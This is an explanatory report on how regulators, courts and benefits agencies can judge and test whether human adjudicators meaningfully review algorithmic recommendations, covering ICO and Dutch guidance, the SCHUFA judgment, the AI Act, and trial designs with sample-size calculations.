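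Under the draft, staff should apply the criteria to every decision, which creates a problem for agencies that measure staff behaviour. Suppose tests show that adjudicators properly review 95% of claims but not the other 5%. On the ICO's reasoning, that 5% would seem to be solely automated decisions, even though the same staff made them with the same training. The agency would know roughly how many there were but not which claimants were entitled to the safeguards. It could avoid this problem by giving the safeguards to everyone.

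*Human review*, part of the ICO's audit toolkit, comes closer to measuring behaviour. It lists automation bias as a reason reviews may not be meaningful. It expects organisations to log each override with the reasons, document their sampling method and accuracy target, and give reviewers a manageable caseload. It also expects reviewers to be independent and to have a say in senior decisions.

An override log has the weaknesses seen in the Polish figures, and asking staff for reasons only when they disagree with the tool makes it easier to agree. The toolkit also recommends logging what reviewers considered in their final decisions. An agency could address both points by requiring one short reason for every decision, whether or not it follows the tool.

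A manageable caseload is easier to check because it can be expressed as a number. If timed reviews show that experienced adjudicators need at least 12 minutes to review a claim properly, someone with six hours a day for reviews can complete at most 30. An agency that assigns 60 a day cannot plausibly say it reviewed each claim properly, and a court could conclude this from a staff rota without evidence of what the adjudicator was thinking.

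The toolkit's most direct test of behaviour is mystery shopping, in which the organisation deliberately gives reviewers misleading information. The toolkit describes doing this "if the human disagrees with the AI", which could test whether reviewers abandon a correct view under pressure, but not whether they notice a wrong output. Planting a wrong output in a file that contains the evidence against it would be a more useful test of deference. The toolkit lists mystery shopping among "options to consider", but lists the override log and the caseload among the ways to meet the ICO's expectations.

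Organisations' own accounts of their checking are a poor substitute for such tests. *Update to automated decision making guidance* (ICO, 2026), the draft's impact assessment, cites a government survey in which 84% of organisations using AI reported checking its outputs and 67% reported significant checking. It also notes that many organisations describe their systems as "decision support", a label that would put them outside the rules on automated decisions but may be wrong. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the ICO spoke to 30 employers about recruitment software and concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions. It adds that the employers did not realise this. Recruitment is a different setting, but a benefits agency that has never tested its staff could easily make the same mistake.

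### The SCHUFA judgment

In the EU, Article 22 still applies in its original form. European data protection authorities read it as a ban with exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law. According to Rijo, their 2017 guidelines require human involvement to be more than "a token review". On 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union extended the article to some organisations that produce a score but leave the decision to somebody else.

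SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and how it had used them. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its method, but treated the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The regional data protection authority took no further action, so she went to court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the Court of Justice.

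The judges held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. Otherwise, the borrower might get no explanation of her score, because the lender making the formal decision might not know how SCHUFA had calculated it, and the rules on automated decisions would not require SCHUFA to tell her.

#### How to measure "draws strongly"

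The German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. This is an agreement rate, which can be high even when the score has little influence. Suppose adjudicators in each of two benefits offices refuse 95 of every 100 claims that a tool recommends refusing. When they can't see the tool's output, those in the first office still refuse 90 of these claims, but those in the second refuse only 45. Seeing the recommendation therefore accounts for 5 refusals in the first office and 50 in the second. A court that saw only the agreement rate would treat the two offices alike, although only the second draws strongly on the tool in the ordinary sense of the words.

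"Draws strongly" is therefore partly an empirical question, and an agency could answer that part by randomly varying what staff see.

How much influence counts as strong is a legal question that no experiment can settle, and the judgment does not give a figure. An average can also hide large differences between staff. If a recommendation changes the outcome in 30% of claims, three adjudicators in ten may be following it every time while the others ignore it. For a claimant whose file goes to one of those three, the tool effectively makes the decision.

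Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, read the judgment as applying even when the person responsible has formal and substantive power to decide. On that reading, training and authority are not a complete defence, because an adjudicator who has both may still draw strongly on the score. The score supplier's duties would also depend on how another organisation's staff behave, so a company that sells risk scores to a benefits agency would have good reason to ask for the agency's test results.

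#### Selecting claims for checks

Following the SCHUFA judgment, the Dutch state secretary for taxation asked the country's data protection authority in 2024 about automated tools that select tax returns and benefit applications. The authority replied in October with *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024). According to the government's summary of the advice in an answer to parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2025), agencies may select people by risk without a specific law if they use the selection only to decide whether to make enquiries or gather information. Any consequences for the person may follow only after meaningful human involvement, and further conditions apply.

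This line is sensible, but it makes the lawfulness of the selection depend on the later review. If investigators treat a flag as proof of fraud, the flag may determine the outcome. To check for this, an agency could add randomly chosen claims to the investigators' queue, as the British department does with advance payments. It could then compare the investigators' findings with those of a second reviewer who doesn't know why each claim was selected.

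### Dutch guidance and the Uber cases

The Dutch data protection authority published general guidance on meaningful human intervention in July 2025. Its press release, *Better decision-making with AI* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), groups the relevant factors under people, technology and design, process, and governance. The authority warns that time pressure or an unclear system can affect the decision. These factors mostly concern the conditions in which assessors work, but one requirement is closer to behaviour. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, assessors must consider all relevant factors, not only the algorithm's inputs.

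That requirement could be demanding in benefits work, where the tool and the adjudicator often have the same form and payslips. An adjudicator who is not allowed to telephone the claimant or request another document has few other factors to consider, however carefully she reads. An evaluator could count how often staff seek information that the tool lacked, and how often it changes their decisions. Swedish caseworkers used such information well when they learned that a jobseeker was about to start work.

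The March 2025 draft had also suggested tracking how often assessors reject the algorithm's output and testing assessors with misleading data (PPC Land, *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions*, 2025). Under both the draft and the ICO's toolkit, an organisation might need to test its staff as well as train them.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million, mainly for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that Uber has appealed. The authority found no human intervention at all, according to *Automated decisions* by CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case. Uber told Reuters that its policies include human reviews, Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator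 fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. If the authority is right that nobody intervened, the case provides little guidance on how much human involvement is enough.

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered dismissals that Uber said people had reviewed. The court examined the facts and found the reviews only symbolic, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam court of appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*. A court can therefore reject a claim of human involvement without a psychological experiment. It will be harder to judge cases in which adjudicators open the file, spend ten minutes on it and still follow the tool.

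### Automation bias in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers a narrower set of tools but places more explicit duties on the people who make and use them. Systems that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits count as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the output, which the article calls automation bias. Article 26(2) requires deployers, such as benefits agencies, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

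These duties do not yet apply to benefit-eligibility systems. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to benefit eligibility, and the later one to AI built into regulated products. Until December 2027, an EU claimant who suspects that an adjudicator simply copied the tool's answer has to rely mainly on the GDPR.

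As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, automation bias. They criticise the Act for naming it only in the provider's duties. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the agency controls workload, training and how managers treat mistakes, all of which can affect automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore interpret the agency's duties under Article 26 as covering it too. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) similarly argue in *Better together? Human oversight as means to achieve fairness* that the Act gives too little guidance on how organisations should arrange oversight.

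Awareness may also achieve little. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will interpret the duty as a requirement to display a warning. The Joint Research Centre's experiment gives their concern some support, because its warning did not make professionals follow the discriminatory tool less than the fair one. However, that warning was about bias in the tool, not the professionals' own tendency to defer to it.

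Naming only one bias could also make staff too sceptical of the tool. A provider worried about Article 14 might design a tool that encourages staff to doubt it, and they might then reject good advice. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act may reflect a choice to tolerate human mistakes so long as machines don't make the decision. That choice could harm claimants if adjudicators refuse claims that the tool correctly recommends for approval, just to show their independence.

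Article 6 of the Act may also create a loophole by exempting some listed systems if the provider judges that they pose no significant risk, for instance because they only support a human assessment. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may defer to a supporting tool too. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, so a tool that scores claimants should not qualify, but a provider might try to claim the exemption for a tool that only summarises claimants' files.

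### Proving automation bias in court

A claimant who alleged automation bias would have to prove how another person reasoned. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that one decision is rarely enough to prove this, because researchers establish a bias from many decisions, usually in an experiment. Re-enacting the office's work after a complaint would probably cost too much, and there is no standard test for the bias. They conclude that courts will have to rely on experts who examine the working conditions and records, including time stamps that suggest a lack of attention.

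They also point out that nobody may know what an unbiased decision would have been. In one of their examples, a provider treats a hiring tool as fair if it selects each group at a rate at least 80% of that for the most-selected group. The tool picks three of ten women and four of ten men, a ratio of 75%, so it fails the provider's test. The employer might still reasonably consider the result fair, and a court would apply discrimination law instead of the provider's 80% threshold.

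Both problems also affect a benefits agency, but less severely. Auditors can verify the correct answers under some eligibility rules, as they did for the food assistance questions in Los Angeles. The reference answer is much less certain for a disability claim that depends on how much pain someone feels. Even then, an evaluator can measure whether the recommendation changes decisions, and needs a reference answer only to show whether those changes were mistakes.

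Cost is also less of an obstacle if the agency tests its staff routinely, because the evidence then exists before anyone complains. Suppose such tests show that adjudicators refuse 12 of every 100 eligible claimants when the tool wrongly recommends refusal, and 4 of every 100 when it recommends approval. If a recommendation to refuse never prevents a refusal, then

share of these refusals due to the recommendation = (12 − 4) ÷ 12 ≈ 67%

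If the office refused an eligible claimant after such a recommendation, the recommendation probably changed the outcome. Proving automation bias would also require evidence in the file that the tool was wrong, and judges may be reluctant to decide one person's case from an office average. But the calculation would still be much more useful to a claimant than a training certificate or a time stamp.

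### The case for a standard based on conditions

These difficulties are a good reason for the law to regulate mainly the conditions in which adjudicators work. An agency can control an adjudicator's caseload and authority but not her thoughts, and it can know in advance whether it complies. A court can check the rota, the software and the approval rules without deciding whether each claim was decided correctly. The same conditions can also cover every claim, while a test of behaviour covers only a sample.

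Behavioural targets can also distort the behaviour they measure. If a tool is right on 98 of every 100 claims, a rule that staff must override at least 5% would force them to reject at least three correct recommendations in every 100. A minimum review time is less harmful, but staff can meet it by leaving the file open.

Conditions also matter. In the test by Beck and colleagues, adding one step to the task changed how often people disagreed with the AI.

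Staff can meet many of the conditions in such a standard and still defer to the tool. The doctors at the insurer Cigna had medical training and the power to approve a payment, but reportedly spent 1.2 seconds on each refusal. They would have met a requirement for training and authority but failed one for enough time. A useful standard therefore has to be specific. It could require that caseloads leave time for a proper review, that overriding the tool takes no more paperwork or approval than accepting it, and that staff can obtain information the tool did not have.

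Regulators would still need behavioural studies to know which conditions belong on the list. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards under the AI Act refer to current research on how people work with AI, including research on biases other than automation bias. They describe testing each oversight arrangement as a possible gold standard but doubt that legislators would require it for all high-risk systems. Their cheaper alternative is a checklist that psychologists have verified. A checklist seems reasonable for small agencies with simple tools, but an agency that decides hundreds of thousands of claims can afford to test its staff.

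TechDispatch suggests a way to connect the two kinds of evidence, though it does not offer a legal interpretation. It argues that where staff rely heavily on recommendations, the organisation should presume that the system is operating autonomously and apply effective oversight. If legislators turned this into a rule of evidence, every agency would have to show at least that its staff have good working conditions. An agency whose staff almost always agree with the tool would also have to show that those staff can recognise when the tool is wrong.

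The same paper defines oversight as meaningful only if it improves the quality of decisions, which is too strict for a legal test. Swedish caseworkers clearly exercised judgement when they departed from their tool, but on average jobseekers did slightly worse over the first six months. By this definition the caseworkers' involvement was not meaningful, although the tool had not made the decisions. The law needs to separate whether staff exercised judgement from whether their judgement improved decisions. An agency whose staff exercise independent but poor judgement needs better training or a better tool rather than a finding that nobody was involved.

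## How an agency can test its own staff: planted errors, deciding first and sample sizes

An agency can test whether its adjudicators follow a tool when it is wrong, even before anyone complains. It can give them files with deliberately wrong outputs, ask them to decide before they see the tool's output, or show the output on only some claims. Only the last two methods are safe to use on live claims.

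### Fake bombs in real luggage

Airports already test staff with planted errors. In threat image projection, the X-ray machine occasionally adds a stored picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener presses a button to report a threat, the system immediately shows her whether it was fake. If it was, she checks the bag again without the added picture.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed almost 1.2 million of these tests on 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The machines added a fake threat to 2.9% of images. Screeners' scores on the fakes predicted how well they did in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. An earlier study found a modest correlation in one dataset and none in another, so an agency shouldn't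 assume the link is strong.

A screener's score became reasonably reliable after about 100 fake threats. At that point its reliability was 0.7, which means that 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners and the rest from luck. When a score has consequences for the person, the usual advice is at least 0.8 and ideally above 0.9. A standard formula gives the reliability of a test *k* times as long:

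new reliability = k × old reliability ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × old reliability)

If 100 fakes give a reliability of 0.7, reaching 0.8 takes about 170 fakes and reaching 0.9 takes about 390. The screeners in the study saw an average of about 1,650 each. An adjudicator who needs 12 minutes per file would spend 20 hours on 100 files with planted errors, so a benefits agency can realistically test an office but seldom an individual.

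One weakness of the airport method that an agency should avoid copying is that some fakes look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, describe a bomb lying at an odd angle to everything else in the tray, and report that about one image in six has a visible flaw. They estimate that without the poorly aligned fakes, screeners would have missed 12.8% of threats instead of 11.7%. The effect is small, but a planted error in a benefits file could be easier to recognise as fake, for example if a date matches nothing else in the file.

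The other weakness is that this version of the test counts only hits and misses, so a screener who reported a threat in every bag would get a perfect score.

### Planting errors in benefit files

The best planted errors are the tool's own past mistakes, which an agency can collect from appeals and expert re-decisions. Two experts decide each file blind, and the agency keeps the files where they agree and the evidence in the file is enough to show that the output is wrong. The agency needs wrong approvals as well as wrong refusals, and misapplied rules as well as wrong figures, because people catch some kinds of error far more easily than others. Most of the test files should have correct outputs, so that an adjudicator who rejects every output does badly.

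The simplest arrangement is a separate session, but it takes a lot of staff time. If one file in ten has a wrong output, an adjudicator has to decide 100 files to meet ten planted errors, which takes 20 hours at 12 minutes each. With one in three, it takes only 6 hours, but staff will soon start looking for errors.

The agency could copy the airport method more closely by changing the names and dates in closed files and slipping them into the ordinary queue. The live claims around them would replace the other 90 files. If each of 50 adjudicators received two planted errors a month, the agency would collect 1,200 decisions a year for about 240 hours of work. To count how often staff reject correct outputs, it would also need some closed files with correct outputs, or an expert review of ordinary overrides.

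The software has to mark these files so that no letter or payment reaches the former claimant. It also has to handle phone calls to the claimant, which a careful adjudicator would often try to make. A test coordinator could take the call and answer from the file.

### Why live claims need a different method

An airport can plant a fake threat in a real bag because checking the bag again takes seconds. Planting a wrong recommendation to refuse a real benefit claim could cost someone their rent money. Even if the agency caught the bad decisions before the letters went out, an adjudicator might already have stopped a payment or demanded more documents. The agency would also miss some of them. If staff accepted 180 of 1,200 planted errors in a year and the later check missed one in 50 of those, three or four people would receive a wrong decision because of an error the agency had planted.

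Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) consider it unethical to show decision-makers a deliberately less favourable score for a real applicant. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, they instead built two models of similar accuracy for a selective American university and randomly chose which model's score, from 1 to 10, admissions officers saw for each of 19,545 applications. The two models' scores differed for 73% of applicants, and nobody knew in advance which score was better.

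Showing the higher of the two scores raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points (standard error 0.33), which could easily be due to chance. Lee and colleagues conclude that the choice of score had little effect on decisions, which is a little strong. Only about 4% of these applicants were admitted when officers saw the lower score, so the top of the confidence interval, about 1.1 percentage points, would still be an increase of roughly a quarter. When the two scores differed, they also did so by only about two points on average.

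A benefits agency could do the same when it replaces one version of a tool with another of similar accuracy. On claims where the versions disagree, the influence score is the refusal rate when staff see "refuse" minus the rate when they see "approve". This measures how much the tool changes decisions, but not whether staff catch its mistakes. Some claimants will still get the less favourable output, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge some of their applicants did, so a second adjudicator should check every refusal in the trial.

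### Deciding first

In this test the adjudicator reads the file, records a decision and says how sure she is. The software locks that answer and then shows her the tool's output, and she may change her mind. The agency can run it on live claims because the test uses the tool's real output.

The record shows every switch towards or away from the tool. If the agency also has reference answers, it can calculate how often staff accept right advice and reject wrong advice. The record also saves expert time, because staff can switch to the tool's answer only where it differs from their first answer. If the two differ on 140 of 1,000 claims, experts need to re-decide those 140 and perhaps a small sample of the rest. For amounts, such as hours of home care, the agency can calculate the weight of advice.

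Deciding first changes the behaviour it measures. The adjudicator has to read the file before she sees the tool's output, and once she has written an answer she may defend it, as the child-protection teams in Douglas County seemed to do. Wang and Baiocchi cite work by Buçinca and colleagues, who found that making people think before they accept advice can reduce over-reliance. The switches therefore show how staff use the tool when they decide first, which may be quite different from how they use it when the output is already on the screen.

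An agency can measure how much the order matters by using closed files and randomising whether staff see the tool's output before or after making their own decision. Suppose it plants 100 wrong outputs in each group. Staff who see the output from the start accept 30. Staff who decide first accept 18, having already made the same mistake on 10 claims and switched to the wrong answer on the other 8. Counting only the switches would suggest that the tool misleads staff on 8 claims in 100. The figure is nearer 20 in ordinary work, where staff see the output from the start, because they accept 30 wrong outputs and would have got about 10 of those claims wrong anyway.

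Adjudicators can also give careless first answers because they know the tool's output is coming. To check for this, the agency can tell them on a random sample of claims that no output will follow. If their first answers are right 94% of the time on those claims and 90% on the others, some of the apparent deference to the tool is a lack of effort before they see its output.

If recording a first answer takes 90 seconds, doing it on 200,000 claims a year would take 5,000 hours, about the working time of three people. Doing it on a random 5% of those claims would take 250 hours. Spending the extra time may be worthwhile if the randomised comparison shows that deciding first prevents many mistakes.

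The agency should decide in advance whether the adjudicator's first answer goes in the claimant's file. A claimant who appeals would want to know if the adjudicator had at first decided to approve the claim. But an adjudicator who expects an appeal body to read her first answer may write down whatever she thinks the tool will say.

### Withholding the output: the Dane County trial

An agency can use a simple method to randomise when staff see an algorithm's output, as a court trial in Dane County did. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes how a clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, which prosecutors could not influence. Court staff calculated risk scores for every case but printed them for the judge, with the tool's recommendation on bail, only if the case number was even. In every case, the judge had a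 police officer's sworn account of the arrest and could hear from both lawyers.

A benefits agency could use the last digit of the claim number to decide which of the tool's outputs to hide from staff, provided that nobody can choose the digit. It would need to store both the hidden and the displayed outputs, or it couldn't tell which decisions would have matched the tool.

Using data on 1,891 first arrests, Imai and colleagues found that the printout had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues published counts from the same trial that show how an overall figure can mislead. The percentages below are calculated from those counts.

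| Tool's recommendation | Judge required cash bail, output hidden | Judge required cash bail, output shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 43.3% of 344 | 51.6% of 335 |
| Release without a deposit | 14.9% of 599 | 11.4% of 613 |
| All cases | 25.2% of 943 | 25.6% of 948 |

The output seems to have moved decisions towards the recommendation in both directions, and the two shifts cancelled out. Only the first shift is statistically significant on a simple test. An agency that compared just its total refusal rates with and without the tool could easily conclude that staff were ignoring it.

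*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) confirmed the shift in the full data. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 45% were released without a deposit when the court had the score and 58% when it did not. But new crime was almost the same in both groups (28% and 27%), and the trial found no significant change in court attendance, days in jail or racial fairness. Griffin and colleagues suggest that the scores were poor at separating high-risk from low-risk people, and that bail affects the behaviour of only about 5% of those arrested. A decision's small effect on behaviour would matter less in a benefits trial, because a wrongful refusal is itself the harm.

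Without waiting for these results, the county announced that from January 2020, four years before the final report, it would print the score for all eligible defendants in custody (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*). Before a trial, an agency should write down what result would make it drop the tool.

#### Estimating mistakes that nobody observes

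To test whether the printout led to better decisions, Imai and colleagues divided arrested people into three groups. "Safe" people would commit no new offence whatever the judge did, "preventable" people would offend only if released, and "risky" people would offend either way. A useful tool should make the judge more lenient with the safe group and stricter with the preventable one. Nobody can see which group a person belongs to, because each person gets only one decision.

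The researchers therefore had to assume that the printout could affect an arrested person's behaviour only through the judge's decision, and that detention never makes anyone more likely to offend. To estimate the size of the effects, they also had to assume that their data included everything relevant that the judge knew. This last assumption is doubtful because the judge sometimes heard about the person's job and family, so they calculated how the results would change if it were false. They found suggestive evidence that the printout made the judge more lenient with women at every level of risk and stricter with risky men, and that it had little effect on racial differences.

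The approach of Ben-Michael and colleagues needs fewer assumptions, and a benefits agency could adapt it. Eligibility does not depend on the decision, so every claimant is either eligible or not, and

wrongful refusals = eligible claimants − correct awards

Suppose an agency shows staff the algorithm's output on a random half of its claims and later checks all the awards. It finds 620 correct awards per 1,000 claims with the output and 600 without. Random assignment puts roughly the same number of eligible people in each half, so there must have been about 20 fewer wrongful refusals per 1,000 with the output. The agency can work this out without reopening any refusals, but it can't tell whether wrongful refusals fell from 100 to 80 per 1,000 or from 30 to 10. With 5,000 claims in each half, a difference of 20 per 1,000 is also only just distinguishable from chance.

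Ben-Michael and colleagues applied this method to the court data and found no significant change in the share of wrong decisions when the judge had the recommendation. Following the tool every time would have meant cash bail for more people who would not have offended.

### What months of use do to a trial

In trials like Dane County's and Colorado's test of drafted questions, habits can carry over between cases where staff see the tool's output and cases where they don't. Suppose adjudicators new to a tool accept 15% of its wrong outputs, those who have long seen its output on every claim accept 25%, and the rate rises steadily with exposure. Staff who see the output on half of their claims will then settle at about 20%, so the trial will understate how much staff would defer to the tool if they saw its output on every claim. Imai and colleagues found no sign that one case affected the next,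 but Wang and Baiocchi note that the test may have been too weak to detect such an effect.

Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" design. Some staff have the tool throughout, some never have it, some get it on different dates, and some start with it and lose it on different dates. Comparing these groups separates the effects of first use, habit and losing the tool. The effect of losing it shows whether the tool has weakened or improved people's own judgement.

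A trial of this kind with 12 monthly stages has 24 different schedules, so it needs at least 24 adjudicators to fill them. In simulations where automation bias grew, the design needed about 175 staff to estimate the tool's overall effect more accurately than claim-by-claim randomisation when past exposure had a strong influence, and about 3,700 when the influence was weak. A smaller agency would do better to randomise claims and repeat its planted-error test after six and twelve months, ideally with some staff still working without the tool for comparison.

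An article in The Parliament Magazine, published while the EU's AI Act was still a draft, called for compulsory randomised trials of human oversight as part of the assessment of high-risk AI. Repeating the trials would also improve this proposal, because a trial at that stage could easily miss any deference that develops after months of use.

### How many decisions a test needs

Suppose an agency suspects that heavier caseloads make adjudicators accept more wrong outputs. It randomly gives half of them a normal caseload and half a heavy one, and plants errors in both groups' queues. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise in acceptance from 10% to 25%, at the usual 5% significance level. The number of planted errors needed in each group is approximately

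n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two acceptance rates and 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. Here that is 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1875) ÷ 0.0225, or 97. A slightly more exact formula gives 100.

These would have to be 100 independent decisions, but decisions by the same person resemble each other. If each adjudicator meets 10 planted errors and the correlation between her decisions is 0.05, the agency must multiply by

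1 + (10 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.45

and so needs 145 decisions in each group, or 15 adjudicators with 10 each. The correlation matters more as each person does more. With 50 planted errors per person the multiplier would be 3.45, so it is better to recruit more adjudicators than to test a few of them harder.

A perfect result also leaves some uncertainty. If staff catch all of 60 planted errors, the highest miss rate that would still produce such a result one time in twenty is the *m* that solves

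(1 − m)⁶⁰ = 0.05

which is 4.9%, so the true miss rate is probably below 5%. If six people made those decisions, with the same correlation as before, the 60 are worth only about 41 independent ones and the limit rises to 7%. One adjudicator who catches 10 out of 10 could still have a true miss rate of 26%. All of these limits apply only to errors like the planted ones.

### The same error with a different claimant

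To test for selective adherence, the agency can make copies of one file, attach the same wrong recommendation to refuse the claim, and randomly vary the claimant's name or another sign of group membership. No adjudicator should see more than one copy. If staff accept the wrong recommendation more often for one group, the cause could be ordinary discrimination rather than selective adherence, the same ambiguity as in the Dutch experiments with teachers' surnames.

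To separate ordinary discrimination from selective adherence, the agency also needs copies with no output. Suppose adjudicators wrongly refuse 5% of each group when they see no output, but 15% of one group and 25% of the other when they see the wrong recommendation. The recommendation has raised wrongful refusals by 10 percentage points in the first group and 20 in the second, and selective adherence is the 10-point difference between those increases.

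The estimate combines four rates, each with its own random error:

n per cell = 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0475 + 0.1275 + 0.1875) ÷ 0.10² ≈ 322

That makes about 1,290 decisions in total, compared with 200 for the caseload test before the allowance for repeated decisions. To detect a difference of 5 points instead of 10, the agency would need about 4,800. If each adjudicator decides files of all four kinds, her general strictness largely cancels out, so the multiplier of 1.45 is probably unnecessary here. Even so, only a large agency could run this test by itself. Smaller ones could pool their results if they used the same files. An agency that plants only 60 errors and finds no difference between groups has learned very little about selective adherence.

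### Staff who expect a test

Adjudicators who know about planted errors may take more care than usual. The airport screeners knew that the system was monitoring them, and their scores still predicted their results in the covert tests. But in Colorado's unemployment trial, being watched may have improved adjudicators' work even without the tool. An agency should tell staff that the tests exist, but not which files are tests. It can check whether staff recognise the test files by asking them to guess afterwards and by comparing the time they spend on test files and similar live claims. If they spend 14 minutes on test files and 9 on live claims, the test overstates how careful they usually are.

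Buser and colleagues cite research showing that people are worse at spotting things that seldom appear, and airports use fake threats partly to counter this. If a benefits tool is wrong on 2% of claims, a test session with errors in a third of the files will make staff seem much more alert than they are. Planting two errors a month among 600 live claims would raise the error rate only from 2% to 2.3%, so testing staff this way should give more realistic results.

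### Targets and surveillance

Staff can meet an override target by rejecting outputs on claims where the decision hardly matters. A target for catching planted errors is harder to game, but staff could still reject anything slightly unusual or warn each other about test files. The agency can counter this by also counting the correct outputs staff reject and by replacing old test files. The airport in Buser and colleagues' study replaced at least 10% of its fake images each year.

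Managers can cheat too, by planting obvious errors. In Britain, a contractor creates the fake items for airports and reviews the resulting images for the aviation authorities, according to QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*. An auditor or regulator could likewise keep the test files for benefits agencies.

Staff and their unions may object that such tests are surveillance, and the airport precedent partly supports them. The EU requires extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores. An agency might promise to use its results only to improve the tool and later use them to discipline staff.

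Individual scores would be too unreliable for discipline anyway. An adjudicator given two planted errors a month would need more than four years to reach 100, the number at which airport scores became moderately reliable. The sample-size calculations above also require only group results. The agency can therefore give each adjudicator private feedback, delete the names once it has calculated the correlation within each person's decisions, and publish figures for whole offices. It should put these terms in a written agreement with staff before the first test, because staff are unlikely to believe a promise made after someone has failed.

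Another reply is that agencies already log overrides and review times, which managers can use against staff even though neither shows whether a decision was right. In a planted-error test, the adjudicator at least has a file that contains the evidence she needs to find the error. The test can also help her, because if a whole office misses the same kind of error when caseloads double, that is good evidence for hiring more people.
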